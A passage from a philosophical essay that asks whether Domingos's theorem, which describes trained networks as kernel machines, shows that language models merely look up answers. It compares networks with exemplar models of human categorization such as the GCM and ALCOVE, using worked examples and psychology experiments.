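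Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, presents a choice between processing based on representations and "memorization and stochastic table look-up". He uses "representation" to mean, roughly, an internal state that carries information about something and helps the system deal with it reliably, as a map of Toronto helps someone get around the city. A system that represents numbers and has a method for combining them should be able to work out 13 × 12, which is missing from a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12.

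Yetman cites Emily Bender and colleagues among those who appear to favor the lookup view. In 2021 they described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman notes that this may mean only that models generate text according to how words occur together, which nearly everyone accepts. The description challenges his view only if it means that models do so by drawing at random from a table of memorized sequences.

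Other skeptics compare language models to a table that allows inexact matches. Yetman's example is a translation program that has learned the French for "cat" and "kitten" but not for "kitty". If it groups words by the pairs of letters in them, it will place "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it as *chaton*. Such a table is much closer to a kernel machine than Block's machine is. Yetman replies that these groupings are themselves representations of features of the input. If he is right, retrieval by similarity is one way of using representations, and the theorem gives the skeptic no reason to deny that networks have representations.

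*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) quantifies Block's verdict. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log₂ *m* / (*mb*), which falls towards 0 as the table grows. With ten-bit entries, a table of 1,024 entries scores about 0.001, and one of roughly a million scores about 0.000002. The score is low because the table stores every answer separately. Domingos's superposition avoids this, since the storage it needs does not depend on the number of examples. A network could therefore be a kernel machine in his sense without scoring as low as the table.

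The theorem also does not distinguish networks that memorize from networks that have learned something more general. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that first memorized answers to problems in modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. With further training, it learned a general method and then lost the memorized answers. If the theorem applies to this network at all, it applies both before and after the change.

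### Performance far from the training data

A skeptic can give up the claim that models retrieve exact answers and still hold that they succeed only on problems close to their training data. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the more sophisticated skeptical position. They support it with evidence that superficial changes to a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse, so the weakness Domingos described in 2020 remains.

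But models have since solved problems that seem very far from anything in their training data. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the question was whether a space can match the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. The model proved that such a space exists, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the result.

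No one had settled the conjecture before, so the model cannot have retrieved a finished proof from its training data. That rules out an exact lookup table. The result also counts against the expectation that networks generally fail on problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

This case does not refute the theorem or the more sophisticated skeptic. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) reports that one of the model's two proofs follows a research program he helped develop. It uses "lasagna modules", mathematical tools that he and two colleagues had defined in published papers, so much of the material for that proof was available in advance. The theorem also defines distance in terms of gradients, so a proof that is new to mathematicians may still be close to the training data in the relevant sense. But a skeptic who makes this reply needs a measure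 of closeness that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. Otherwise no achievement could count against the claim.

A language model writes a long proof piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Even if every piece is a weighted sum over training examples, the theorem does not show that the whole proof is a single act of retrieval. But if Block is right that no performance is sufficient for intelligence, writing the proof does not show that the model thinks either.

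Mathematicians' reactions to an earlier set of OpenAI solutions suggest that work can reuse old material and still be original. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized his own technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two problems that he wrote could not be farther apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they apply again and again.

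## The argument from human categorization against that view

The skeptic's reasoning needs a general claim, that any system which answers by matching new cases against stored ones is mindless. The argument from precedent offers people as a counterexample. It has three premises:

1. Human categorization is at least partly exemplar-based.
2. Exemplar models are kernel methods.
3. Human categorization is cognition.

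If all three are true, some cognition is kernel-like, so being kernel-like does not entail being mindless.

The words "at least partly" make premise 1 easier to defend, because the argument from precedent requires only that exemplar processing could be part of how people categorize. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* concludes that it could, though the paper also presents evidence that Kruschke's exemplar model, ALCOVE, cannot explain how people learn rules.

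However, the conclusion follows only if premises 1 and 3 are about the same thing. If people classify partly by exemplars and partly by rules, a skeptic can say that only the rule-based part involves thinking. Premise 3 must therefore cover the exemplar-based part in particular, which makes it more controversial than it looks.

### What one counterexample can do

People could be a counterexample to the claim that everything kernel-like is mindless, but that wouldn't show that any neural network thinks. Similarly, whales are a counterexample to the claim that everything living in the sea is a fish, but they don't show that herring are not fish. Block used the same logic when he offered one imaginary machine as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence.

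A skeptic can still make the weaker claim that kernel-like systems usually don't think. Most familiar kernel machines are programs for tasks like sorting handwritten digits, and nobody supposes that those programs think. The theorem is therefore some evidence that networks don't think, but it is weak evidence, because a network that can write mathematical proofs has little in common with a digit sorter beyond being kernel-like.

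A skeptic can also add a premise, such as that nothing thinks without a body. That might be true, but it would count equally against a network that was not a kernel machine, so Domingos's theorem would add nothing to the argument.

The argument from precedent does not seem to have a single author. Psychologists and computer scientists have published its parts, mostly for other purposes. *A Tutorial on Kernel Methods for Categorization* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2007) describes kernel methods as closely related to exemplar theories. In *Does Cognitive Science Need Kernels?* (2009), Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann use this relation to argue that kernel methods have "neural and psychological plausibility".

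*Similarity, kernels, and the fundamental constraints on cognition* (Shahbazi, Raizada and Edelman, 2016) probably comes closest to the whole argument. It lists four problems for any system that learns from the statistics of its world. The system must cope with uncalibrated senses, estimate how similar things are, learn from few examples that have many features, and find a simple boundary between categories. The paper argues that kernel-like computation in the brain would suit all four. If so, kernel-like processing is roughly what one should expect of a mind that learns from experience, but this does not show that brains actually use it.

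*The New Associationism* (2026) considers the reverse question of whether the success of neural networks is a reason to treat them as models of human cognition. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) tested standard neural networks by adapting a method that psychologists use to tell whether people generalize from exemplars or from rules, and found that the networks generalize from exemplars. This evidence does not depend on Domingos's theorem, so the comparison with exemplar models would keep some support even if the theorem turned out to apply poorly to real networks.

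### Exemplar models as estimates of probability

Premise 2 is a mathematical claim, and Ashby and Alfonso-Reese established much of it in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995).

Suppose someone has to tell two species of lizard apart by the length of their tails. If they knew how common each species was, and how common each tail length was within it, they could calculate the probability that a particular lizard belongs to species A. They don't know these things, so they have to estimate them from the lizards they have seen. A standard method for this is **kernel density estimation**, which the statistician Emanuel Parzen described in 1962. It works as follows:

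1. Draw a small hump over each tail length observed in species A. The hump over xⱼ has the height K(x, xⱼ) at length x, and its total area is 1.
2. Average the humps. The result, (1/n_A) Σ K(x, xⱼ), estimates how common each length is in species A, where n_A is the number of A lizards seen.
3. Estimate how common species A is by its share of all the lizards seen, n_A/n.
4. Multiply the two estimates. The n_A cancels, which leaves (1/n) Σ K(x, xⱼ), where the sum covers the A lizards.
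5. Do the same for species B, and divide the result for A by the total for both species.

The 1/n also cancels in the last step, so the estimated probability of A is the summed K for the A lizards divided by the summed K for all the lizards. This is the formula of the generalized context model (GCM) with K as the similarity function. A person who follows the GCM therefore gives the same answers as a statistician who uses Parzen's method, even without knowing any statistics.

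Ashby and Alfonso-Reese also showed that exemplar models predict nearly optimal performance in most applications. This is because the models' estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as observations accumulate. Someone who learns from examples therefore ends up agreeing with someone who knew the true distributions. Parzen's method is consistent only if the hump around each observation narrows as the number of observations grows. If a learner's sensitivity never changed, its estimate of the category would stay blurred no matter how many members it had seen.

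Parzen's method also connects exemplar models to neural networks. Domingos points out that his theorem makes every probabilistic model learned by gradient descent a form of kernel density estimation. The GCM and a trained network of this kind would then belong to the same family of statistical methods, although they measure similarity very differently.

### The GCM and ALCOVE as kernel machines

A kernel machine adds up weighted similarities and passes the total through a function, g. With two categories, the GCM can take nearly the same form. Write S(A) and S(B) for the summed similarities, and let logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Then

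P(A) = S(A) / [S(A) + S(B)] = logistic(log S(A) − log S(B))

because exp(log S(B) − log S(A)) is S(B)/S(A), and 1/(1 + S(B)/S(A)) is A's share of the total.

The match is imperfect because the GCM takes the logarithm of each category's total separately, while a kernel machine has only one total. But the GCM gives A the higher probability whenever S(A) − S(B) is positive. That difference is a weighted sum of similarities, with a weight of +1 for each member of A and −1 for each member of B. A kernel machine with those weights therefore favors the same category as the GCM, and the two differ only in how strongly they favor it.

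ALCOVE fits the definition exactly. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, built it as a neural network with three layers of nodes:

- Each input node represents one dimension of the psychological space, and has an attention weight.
- Each exemplar node represents one training item. Its activation is the similarity between that item and the probe, which ALCOVE calculates as the GCM does.
- Each category node adds up the activations of the exemplar nodes, after multiplying each by an exemplar weight. These weights can be negative, so an exemplar can count against a category.

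If O(A) and O(B) are the resulting totals, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = exp(φ O(A)) / [exp(φ O(A)) + exp(φ O(B))] = logistic(φ [O(A) − O(B)])

where φ is a constant that determines how decisively the model responds. Both totals are weighted sums over the same exemplars, so their difference is too. If exemplar *j* has the weight w_Aj for A and w_Bj for B, then

P(A) = logistic( Σⱼ aⱼ K(x, xⱼ) ), with aⱼ = φ (w_Aj − w_Bj)

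This is the formula for a kernel machine in which g is the logistic function and b is 0. Statisticians call it **kernel logistic regression**.

Kruschke describes ALCOVE's response rule as the one used in the GCM, but the two rules can give very different answers. For the card with one small red triangle, the summed similarities were 0.048 for A and 0.24 for B. The GCM compares these sums by their ratio, 1 to 5, and gives A a probability of 0.17. If each exemplar in ALCOVE has a weight of 1 for its own category and 0 for the other, ALCOVE compares the same sums by their difference, 0.192. With φ set to 1, it gives A a probability of 0.45, and it would need a φ of about 8.4 to match the GCM on this card.

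The two models differ most for items unlike anything in memory. Suppose someone has learned that a small pebble, at position 0 on a size scale, belongs to A, and that a larger one, at position 1, belongs to B. The table shows the probability that each model puts a new, larger stone in B, with a sensitivity of 1 and the same exemplar weights and φ as before.

| Position of the new stone | GCM, exponential similarity | GCM, Gaussian similarity, exp(−*d*²) | ALCOVE, exponential similarity |
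|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.9999 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.73 | nearly 1 | 0.50002 |

In ALCOVE, both totals shrink towards 0 as the stone gets larger. Their difference also shrinks towards 0, which the logistic function converts to a probability of one half. Larger exemplar weights delay the fall to chance but can't prevent it. In the GCM, the totals also shrink, but only their ratio matters. With exponential similarity, each further step multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. With Gaussian similarity, the total for A shrinks faster than the total for B, so the probability of choosing B approaches 1.

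Most people would presumably put a boulder with the larger pebble. The GCM does too, even though it contains no rule that large stones belong to B. This shows that a system that works by similarity need not fall back on guesses far from its training data, where Domingos expects networks to perform badly. Whether it guesses depends partly on how it turns similarities into an answer. The GCM's confidence about boulders is justified, though, only if the category extends to stones that large.

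### How ALCOVE learns

ALCOVE adjusts its attention weights and exemplar weights by gradient descent after each answer. An exemplar weight changes in proportion to the error and to how similar its exemplar is to the item just classified.

Kruschke illustrates attention in ALCOVE with four items at the corners of a square, where the two on the left belong to one category and the two on the right to the other. The model increases attention to the horizontal dimension and reduces attention to the vertical one, which makes items in the same category more similar and moves the two categories apart. It can stretch the space along these dimensions but not along a diagonal. This limit supports ALCOVE as a model of people, who tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary.

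Learning from errors can also explain a mistake people make. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, discuss an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which 25 percent of items belonged to a rare category and 75 percent to a common one. One feature appeared in 60 percent of the rare items and 20 percent of the common ones. Among 100 items, about 15 rare ones and 15 common ones had the feature, so an item with it was equally likely to belong to either category. But people who saw only that feature judged the rare category substantially more likely.

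The context model predicts the opposite error. The items that lack the feature, 10 rare and 60 common, still resemble the probe a little, so they add more to the common category's total. If a mismatch scores 0.2, the totals are 15 + 2 = 17 for the rare category and 15 + 12 = 27 for the common one, so the probability of the rare category is 39 percent. Nosofsky and colleagues ran two experiments, one based on this design and one on Medin and Schaffer's. Of the models they compared, only ALCOVE reproduced all the main patterns in people's answers.

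ALCOVE is thus both a serious model of human learning and a kernel machine in the strict sense. It is also a neural network trained by gradient descent, so Domingos's theorem applies to it if its learning steps are small. If people learn categories roughly as ALCOVE does, the theorem also covers some human learning, so it can't be what separates networks from people.

### Kernels without a file of instances

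Machine learning researchers usually require a kernel to equal a dot product as well as measure similarity. That is, there must be some way to turn each item into a list of numbers so that multiplying two items' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the kernel's value for those two items.

Shahbazi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to sort rectangles by area but receives only their lengths and widths. One suitable kernel multiplies the two lengths, multiplies the two widths, adds the results and squares the total. For a 2-by-3 rectangle and a 4-by-1 rectangle, this gives (8 + 3)² = 121. The same number is the dot product of two lists that contain each rectangle's squared length, its squared width and √2 times its area:

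4 × 16 + 9 × 1 + 6√2 × 4√2 = 64 + 9 + 48 = 121

So the kernel makes use of area, although the program never calculates the area of any rectangle.

The context model's similarity function also passes this test. For a single feature, color, on which a mismatch scores *s*, red can be represented by the list (√*s*, √(1 − *s*), 0) and blue by the list (√*s*, 0, √(1 − *s*)). The dot product of red with itself is *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1, and the dot product of red with blue is *s*. For a card with four features, multiplying one entry from each feature's list in every possible combination produces a list of 81 numbers. The dot product of two such lists equals the similarity between the two cards.

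A person who had these lists would not need to remember any cards. Adding up a probe's dot products with several lists gives the same result as taking one dot product with the sum of the lists. The person could therefore keep a single list of 81 numbers for each category, add each new card's list to it, and give the same answers as someone who remembered every card separately. Domingos's superposition works in the same way.

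Ashby and Rosedahl propose that the brain does something similar. In their model, each neuron in a sensory area responds most strongly to one particular item and more weakly to similar ones. These neurons connect to neurons that represent the categories in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. When a person learns that an item belongs to A, the connection from each active sensory neuron to the A neuron becomes stronger, in proportion to how active the sensory neuron is.

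One sensory neuron responds most to the card with one small red triangle. The two members of A have similarities of 0.04 and 0.008 to that card, and each strengthens this neuron's connection to the A neuron in proportion to its similarity. The connection's final strength is therefore proportional to 0.048, A's summed similarity, and it determines the A neuron's response when the card appears. Ashby and Rosedahl prove that, under suitable conditions, the model makes the same predictions as the GCM without storing a record of any single card.

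This weakens a common objection to exemplar theory. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals, describes a vervet monkey that classifies by exemplars as having "a Rolodex of eagles". The monkey sees a shape in the sky and compares it with eagle 56, then with eagle 208, and is still comparing when the eagle catches it. A monkey with Ashby and Rosedahl's connections would not have to search, so the objection applies only to one way of carrying out the calculation.

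### The reply that people look things up too

A skeptic can accept that people classify partly by exemplars but still deny that this part involves any thinking. On this view, a person who recognizes a dog by its resemblance to other dogs is consulting a mental lookup table, and does their thinking at other times and by other means.

Some facts support this reply. People often say they recognized someone "without thinking". Ashby and Rosedahl note that exemplar theorists assume people are not aware of using remembered instances when they classify. According to the review of animal research, an animal that only remembered individual eagles would have no general idea of an eagle.

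*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the reply a more principled basis. It argues that memory-based strategies can predict reliably in familiar conditions without amounting to systematic understanding, and that one agent may combine "pockets of memorization with real understanding". For example, a zoologist might recognize animals by resemblance and also understand how they evolved. So the skeptic can call exemplar-based categorization mindless without implying the absurd conclusion that people are mindless.

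The first problem with the reply is that it makes "mindless" a much weaker criticism. If people diagnose illnesses and recognize their spouses by mindless lookup, then a mindless network could do these tasks well, and in the same way a person does.

The reply may also apply to more of human thinking than the skeptic wants. Shahbazi and colleagues quote David Hume, who held that all our reasoning about matters of fact is "founded on a species of Analogy" and is more certain the more similar the cases are. If Hume was right and matching by similarity is mindless, then nearly all of what people call thinking is mindless. The skeptic could reasonably avoid this conclusion by distinguishing thoughtful uses of similarity from mindless ones, but the distinction would have to rest on something other than whether a system is kernel-like.

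Block's concession about human intelligence also poses a small problem for a skeptic who relies on him. It is small because he made the concession for the case where all human intelligence works like his machine, and exemplar theories cover only categorization.

Domingos's theorem covers a network's entire output, but it doesn't distinguish memorizing from learning a general method, as the example of modular addition illustrated. It therefore can't establish the skeptic's most promising reply, that lookup is only part of what people do but all that a network does. For that, the skeptic needs evidence about what happens inside the network or how it handles unfamiliar problems.

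The same is true if one judges understanding by compression, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats as necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding. A complete file of remembered cards compresses nothing, so it fails this test. The list of 81 numbers might pass because it stays the same size even if the person sees a million cards, although both use the same kernel and give identical answers.

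The argument from precedent has a weak point in its use of "cognition". Psychologists use the word for mental processing of any kind, including processing that people are unaware of. If premise 3 uses it this way, the premise is hardly controversial, but the argument then shows only that a kernel-like system can have cognition in this broad sense. Block asked whether a system is intelligent, which in his view requires a certain richness of processing. To answer him, a defender would have to show that classifying by exemplars is rich enough.

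## The view that the human case does not carry over to trained networks

The argument from precedent depends on a likeness between people and networks that may be little more than the shared word "kernel". Exemplar theorists use a kernel to describe how a person gets from memories to an answer, while Domingos uses one to restate the result of training. A critic can therefore accept everything exemplar theorists say about people and still deny that it bears on networks.

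### A hypothesis and a redescription

The GCM is a hypothesis about what happens when people classify something, and experiments could refute it. For the probe 0101 in Medin and Schaffer's six-item example, the model predicts more A answers than B answers for any *s* between 0 and 1, provided a mismatch counts equally on every feature. If people had reliably preferred B, this version of the model could not have fit their answers with any such *s*.

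Domingos's theorem, by contrast, holds for any differentiable model that learns by gradient descent in small enough steps, whatever the model does with its inputs. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it to Adam and other training methods that engineers use. For these methods the formula gives the network's average output over random choices of training batches, with an error proportional to the step size.

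A prototype model, the main rival of exemplar models in psychology, keeps one point for each category and scores a new item by its closeness to each point. If gradient descent adjusts the points, the theorem lets us write the model's output as a weighted sum over its training items, even though the model stores none of them. Kernel form in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish prototype models from exemplar models.

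Domingos also applies the theorem to convex problems, which he treats as having a single best solution. He points out that this solution is a kernel machine even if another method found it, because gradient descent would have found it too. So a model's kernel form doesn't show how the model learned, let alone how it answers.

Two kernel formulas give ALCOVE's answers. Its own formula lists the steps it takes when a probe arrives. The other comes from the theorem and uses a different kernel, which combines gradients from the whole of training. Neither ALCOVE nor any other trained network calculates anything like this second kernel when it answers, because the calculation requires the weights from every earlier moment of training and the network keeps only the final ones.

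Researchers may learn little about a network's process from measuring its kernel. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* describes a network that received 64 positions, two of them marked, and had to determine whether the middle position lay between the marks. Copying the answer from the nearest training example doesn't solve this task, because inputs equally close to a given one can need different answers. After training the network on 1,024 examples, the researchers tested it on all 2,016 possible inputs. It classified every one correctly, which confirmed that it had found an optimal method. Its kernel was highest for pairs of inputs that shared exactly one mark, but the researchers found it very hard to tell from this how the network separated the two answers.

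Some kernel theories of networks make predictions that could fail. If a network is extremely wide and starts with suitable weights, those weights hardly move during training. The dot products between gradients then stay almost constant, so anyone can calculate the kernel before training begins and use it to predict what the network will learn. This fixed kernel is called the **neural tangent kernel**. It describes real networks poorly. Guo and colleagues report that the best networks consistently outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by substantial margins.

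In a newer theory, the kernel adapts to the data. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive explicit formulas for such kernels in infinitely wide networks. These kernels made smaller errors on benchmark datasets than fixed ones. Theories of this kind have much the same status as the GCM because they specify a particular kernel. The skeptic's argument, however, relies on Domingos's theorem, which does not specify one.

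A redescription can still be informative. Jäkel and colleagues believe that kernel methods could help explain cognition at several levels: the problem a system solves, the steps it takes, and the hardware that carries them out. But the theorem mainly concerns which answers result, while "it looks up the answer" is a claim about the steps that produce them.

### Weights that depend on the query

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, use a strict definition of a kernel machine, in which the weight aᵢ on each training item and the constant b must be the same for every query. The formula in Domingos's theorem does not meet this definition. Its b is the untrained network's output for the query. Its aᵢ is an average of the errors on item *i*, weighted by how similar the item and the query were at each moment of training, so the same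 item can have different weights for different queries.

Suppose a network is trained to score sandwiches as +1 and other foods as −1, and starts with an output of 0 for everything. It learns from two examples, correcting its output for a panini in the first stage of training and for a taco in the second. The panini's error, meaning the correct score minus the network's output, is 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second. The taco's error is −1 in both. The similarities below are again invented.

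| Query | Similarity to panini, first stage | Similarity to panini, second stage | Total for panini | Total for taco | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilled cheese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Hot dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |

The totals are the path kernel, and they are identical for the two foods. An ordinary kernel machine that used this kernel would have to give both foods the same answer, whatever its weights. The network classes the grilled cheese as a sandwich and the hot dog as something else, because the panini has a weight of 0.9 for the grilled cheese and 0.1 for the hot dog. In the GCM, by contrast, the same few parameters apply to every probe, so two probes with the same similarities to every stored instance must get the same answer.

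If the weights could take any value for each query, the kernel form would be trivial, because any number is a multiple of any other number except 0. In the theorem, the history of training determines the weights, but they can still be very large or even undefined, because the similarity at a given moment can be negative. Suppose that a query's similarity to the panini is 0.5 in the first stage and −0.4 in the second. The total is 0.1, yet the panini adds 0.5 to the answer, so its weight is 5 even though its error was never more than 1. If the second similarity is −0.5, the total is 0 and no weight can account for what the panini adds. The formula then fails because Domingos's proof divides by the total.

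In *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, his slides for a talk, Domingos replies that the coefficients depend on the query "only through kernels". That is true in the example, where the panini's weight varies only because the similarities in the two stages vary. But the path kernel adds up these similarities, losing the timing that distinguishes the grilled cheese from the hot dog.

He also offers a version of the theorem that moves the errors into the kernel so that every item has the same weight. This gives the right answers in the example, but the result may no longer be a kernel. Bell and colleagues require a kernel to be symmetric, meaning that the order of the two items doesn't matter. If the panini and the taco are similar only in the second stage, the taco affects the answer for the panini, but not the other way around.

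A trained network is more accurately described as a sum of many kernel machines. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* points out that the change in a network's output at any moment of training has exactly the form of a kernel machine, with the same weights for every query. In the example, the first-stage machine gives the panini a weight of 1 and the taco −1, and the second-stage machine gives them 0 and −1.

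Bell and colleagues show that for one type of network these machines combine into one. The network is a classifier that outputs the log probability of each category, and its loss for an item is minus the log probability of the correct category. When that output rises, the loss falls by the same amount, so the item's weight stays the same throughout training and for every query. The proof also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the weights in its last layer to 0. The proof doesn't require infinitely small training steps, and they confirmed the result on realistic networks to the limit of the computer's precision. Since Domingos describes this loss as standard practice in deep learning, the result answers the objection about weights for many real classifiers.

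However, the size of the error, which made the weights vary, is now part of the kernel. As a network becomes sure of the right answer for a training item, the log probability becomes less sensitive to changes in the network's weights, so the item's gradient shrinks. The kernel also treats training items and new items differently, because within each step a training item's gradient is held fixed while a new item's gradient varies. By contrast, similarity in the GCM depends only on the distance between two items in psychological space.

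A kernel that changes during learning does not by itself separate networks from exemplar models. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) shows the disadvantage of fixed kernels on an artificial task where only a few combinations of the inputs matter. Even the best kernel method with fixed features made large errors, a two-layer network did better, and three-layer networks could learn features that both missed. But *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) argues that ordinary kernel machines can also learn which features matter if engineers retrain them repeatedly and reweight the inputs each time. The attention weights in ALCOVE, an exemplar model, do a similar job.

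### Where the training items go

In the GCM, forgetting one stored example removes one term from the sums and leaves the other terms unchanged. Trained networks have no equivalent, because leaving one item out of the training data would have changed the path the weights followed during training, and might have changed the query's similarity to every remaining item.

This difference matters less than it seems to, because the GCM doesn't need a separate record of each card. Ashby and Rosedahl's model of the brain produces the same predictions from strengthened connections. *Kernel methods in machine learning* describes a related classifier that represents each item by a list of numbers, averages the lists in each category, and assigns a new item to the category with the nearer average. This sounds like a prototype model, but the same classifier can also work from similarities to the individual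 examples. The squared distance from a query to a category's average is

K(x, x) − 2 × (average similarity of x to the members) + (average similarity among the members)

where the last average includes each member's similarity to itself.

If every mismatch scores 0.2, the card with one small red triangle has a squared distance of 1 − 2 × 0.024 + 0.6 = 1.552 from A's average and 1 − 2 × 0.12 + 0.504 = 1.264 from B's, so the card goes to B. The classifier would give the same answers whether it stored two averages or four cards.

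Psychological spaces also usually have few dimensions, while kernel methods often represent each item as a very long list of numbers. To resolve this apparent conflict, Shahbazi and colleagues argue that the number of training items limits how complicated the learned boundary can be, however long the lists are. With four stored cards, a kernel machine has only four similarities to combine, even though each card's list contains 81 numbers.

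The reply about storage weakens the argument from precedent. If the GCM is compatible with both separate and combined storage, then its success in predicting people's answers is not evidence that people consult individual memories. People and networks are still alike in the answers they give, but possibly not in how they reach them.

### The same standard for lookup tables

These objections to the argument from precedent also weaken the skeptic's own case, because if the theorem is too loose a redescription of networks to support that argument, it is also too loose to show that they look things up. A lookup table stores separate entries, and each entry has the same content for every query. A network keeps no separate entries, and in the example the panini counts nine times as much for the grilled cheese as for the hot dog, despite equal total similarity. In both respects, the theorem describes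 something even less like a lookup table than the GCM is.

Guo and colleagues still describe prediction as "kernel-weighted retrieval" from a memory of features. This is a natural reading of the formula, but the mathematics doesn't require it, because the network computes its output by running the query through its final weights.

The skeptic could instead adopt the strict result of Bell and colleagues, under which many classifiers are kernel machines. But ALCOVE, an exemplar model of human categorization, is also a kernel machine, so the human precedent applies again to the charge that such systems only look things up. The skeptic cannot reasonably use a loose sense of "kernel" for networks and a strict one for people.

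The skeptic would do better to cite evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* reports that a network learned to fill in outlines of shapes with 99.8 percent overlap between its answers and the correct ones. On one shape that was more complicated, the overlap was only 51 percent, although a simple procedure would have solved it. This is good evidence that the network had not learned the procedure. But the network that was right about all 2,016 inputs also has a kernel form, so something more specific than kernels must explain the failure.

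### One operation and a whole mind

Even if networks were kernel machines in exactly the sense that the GCM is, the human precedent might not cover them, because exemplar retrieval is only one of the things a person does. The GCM starts with points in a psychological space, so the person must already have perceived the item's features. It ends with a category, which the person then uses. Someone who decides that an animal is a dog may go on to wonder whose it is and plan a way around it. A network that only compares inputs with stored examples may be more like a catalogue, which is useful to a historian but cannot do history itself.

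This objection doesn't undermine the skeptic's own position in the same way, since it accepts that people and networks share one operation. But it assumes that networks do nothing else, which the theorem doesn't show. A single formula for a network's output is no evidence that the network computes it without intermediate stages. Calculating the path kernel involves running both items through every layer of the network. *The New Associationism* notes evidence that, at least in vision, successive layers respond to increasingly abstract features, from edges and textures to parts of objects. Something like perception may therefore take place inside the kernel.

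*The New Associationism* also distinguishes slow training from the fast processing of a new input. Training adjusts a network gradually in response to its errors, much as psychologists once thought conditioning worked in animals. But the paper argues that the result "is not itself associationist" and looks much more like reasoning. The distinction is sound, and it weakens any attempt to infer how the fast process works from the theorem, which explains an answer by its training history. It is harder to establish that the fast process is reasoning, because much of the evidence is good performance, and Block's machine also performs well though it only looks up its answers.

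Many AI systems also contain more than a trained network. An image generator starts with random noise and removes it a little at a time. Its network learns the steps, but engineers write the loop that repeats them. Some chess programs learn to predict how promising a position is and use these predictions to choose moves. In such systems the network's output feeds into a larger process, as exemplar retrieval does in a person, and the theorem covers only the network.

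## Whether people do classify by stored instances

The argument from precedent depends on people classifying at least partly by stored instances. Psychologists have disputed whether they do since the 1970s, and have mostly tested it by comparing exemplar models with prototype models. The comparison is difficult because the two kinds of model make the same predictions about most categories.

### The early evidence for prototypes

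By the late 1970s, two findings favored prototypes, but the context model predicts both without a stored prototype. People classify a prototype they have never seen about as quickly and accurately as the items they trained on, and over the following days their accuracy declines more slowly on the prototype than on the trained items.

Medin and Schaffer observed similar forgetting in people who had learned six cards. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 means guessing, the average score for the trained cards fell from 5.3 to 4.4 over a week, while the score for new cards barely changed, from 3.9 to 3.8. Because the new cards' scores started closer to guessing and had less room to fall, Medin and Schaffer separately analyzed the three new cards that people had classified clearly better than chance. People kept 64 percent of their initial advantage over guessing on those three, but only 41 percent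 on the trained cards.

In 1993, Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients classified new dot patterns about as well as other people did, but were much worse at recognizing the patterns they had trained on. This seemed to be stronger evidence for a separate memory of categories. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 1998 that an exemplar model with a lower sensitivity parameter gives the same result. Someone with a blurred memory of many patterns may be able to tell that a pattern resembles them, but not whether it is one of them.

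Prototype theory has trouble explaining some results with dot patterns. In one experiment that Medin and Schaffer discuss, the patterns in every category were equally far from their prototype on average. People learned a category faster when some dots had moved far and others hardly at all than when every dot had moved about the same distance. A prototype model predicts no difference, whereas the context model predicts one because it gives more weight to a single close match than to several moderate ones. But this explanation assumes that distances on the page roughly match the distances people perceive.

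### Medin and Schaffer's four experiments

Medin and Schaffer compared the context model with a broad class of models, including prototype models, that treat each feature as separate evidence and add it up. To tell the models apart, they needed items that were near the prototype but not near many members of their own category, or near many members but not near the prototype. Thirty-two people took part in each experiment.

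In the first experiment, people learned cards that varied in shape, size, color and position, each coded 0 or 1. Category A contained 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. Two of the new cards, 0111 and 1000, were opposites on every feature. If features count separately, people should put 0111 in A as often as they put 1000 in B. But 0111 is one feature away from two members of A and from no member of B, while 1000 is one feature away from one member of each category. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the context model predicts 82 percent A answers for 0111 and 56 percent B answers for 1000. People did classify 0111 more confidently, and the same happened with two other pairs.

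This comparison was somewhat unfair to prototype models, because no weighted sum of the features separates those two categories. In the next two experiments, Medin and Schaffer therefore used categories that a weighted sum could separate. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The important comparison was between 1110 and 1010. The table again uses a score of 0.2 for a mismatch in the context model.

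| | 1110 | 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared with A's prototype, 1111 | 3 | 2 |
| Members of A that differ on one feature | 1 | 2 |
| Members of B that differ on one feature | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of A in the context model | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Average errors while learning, shapes | 4.9 | 3.3 |
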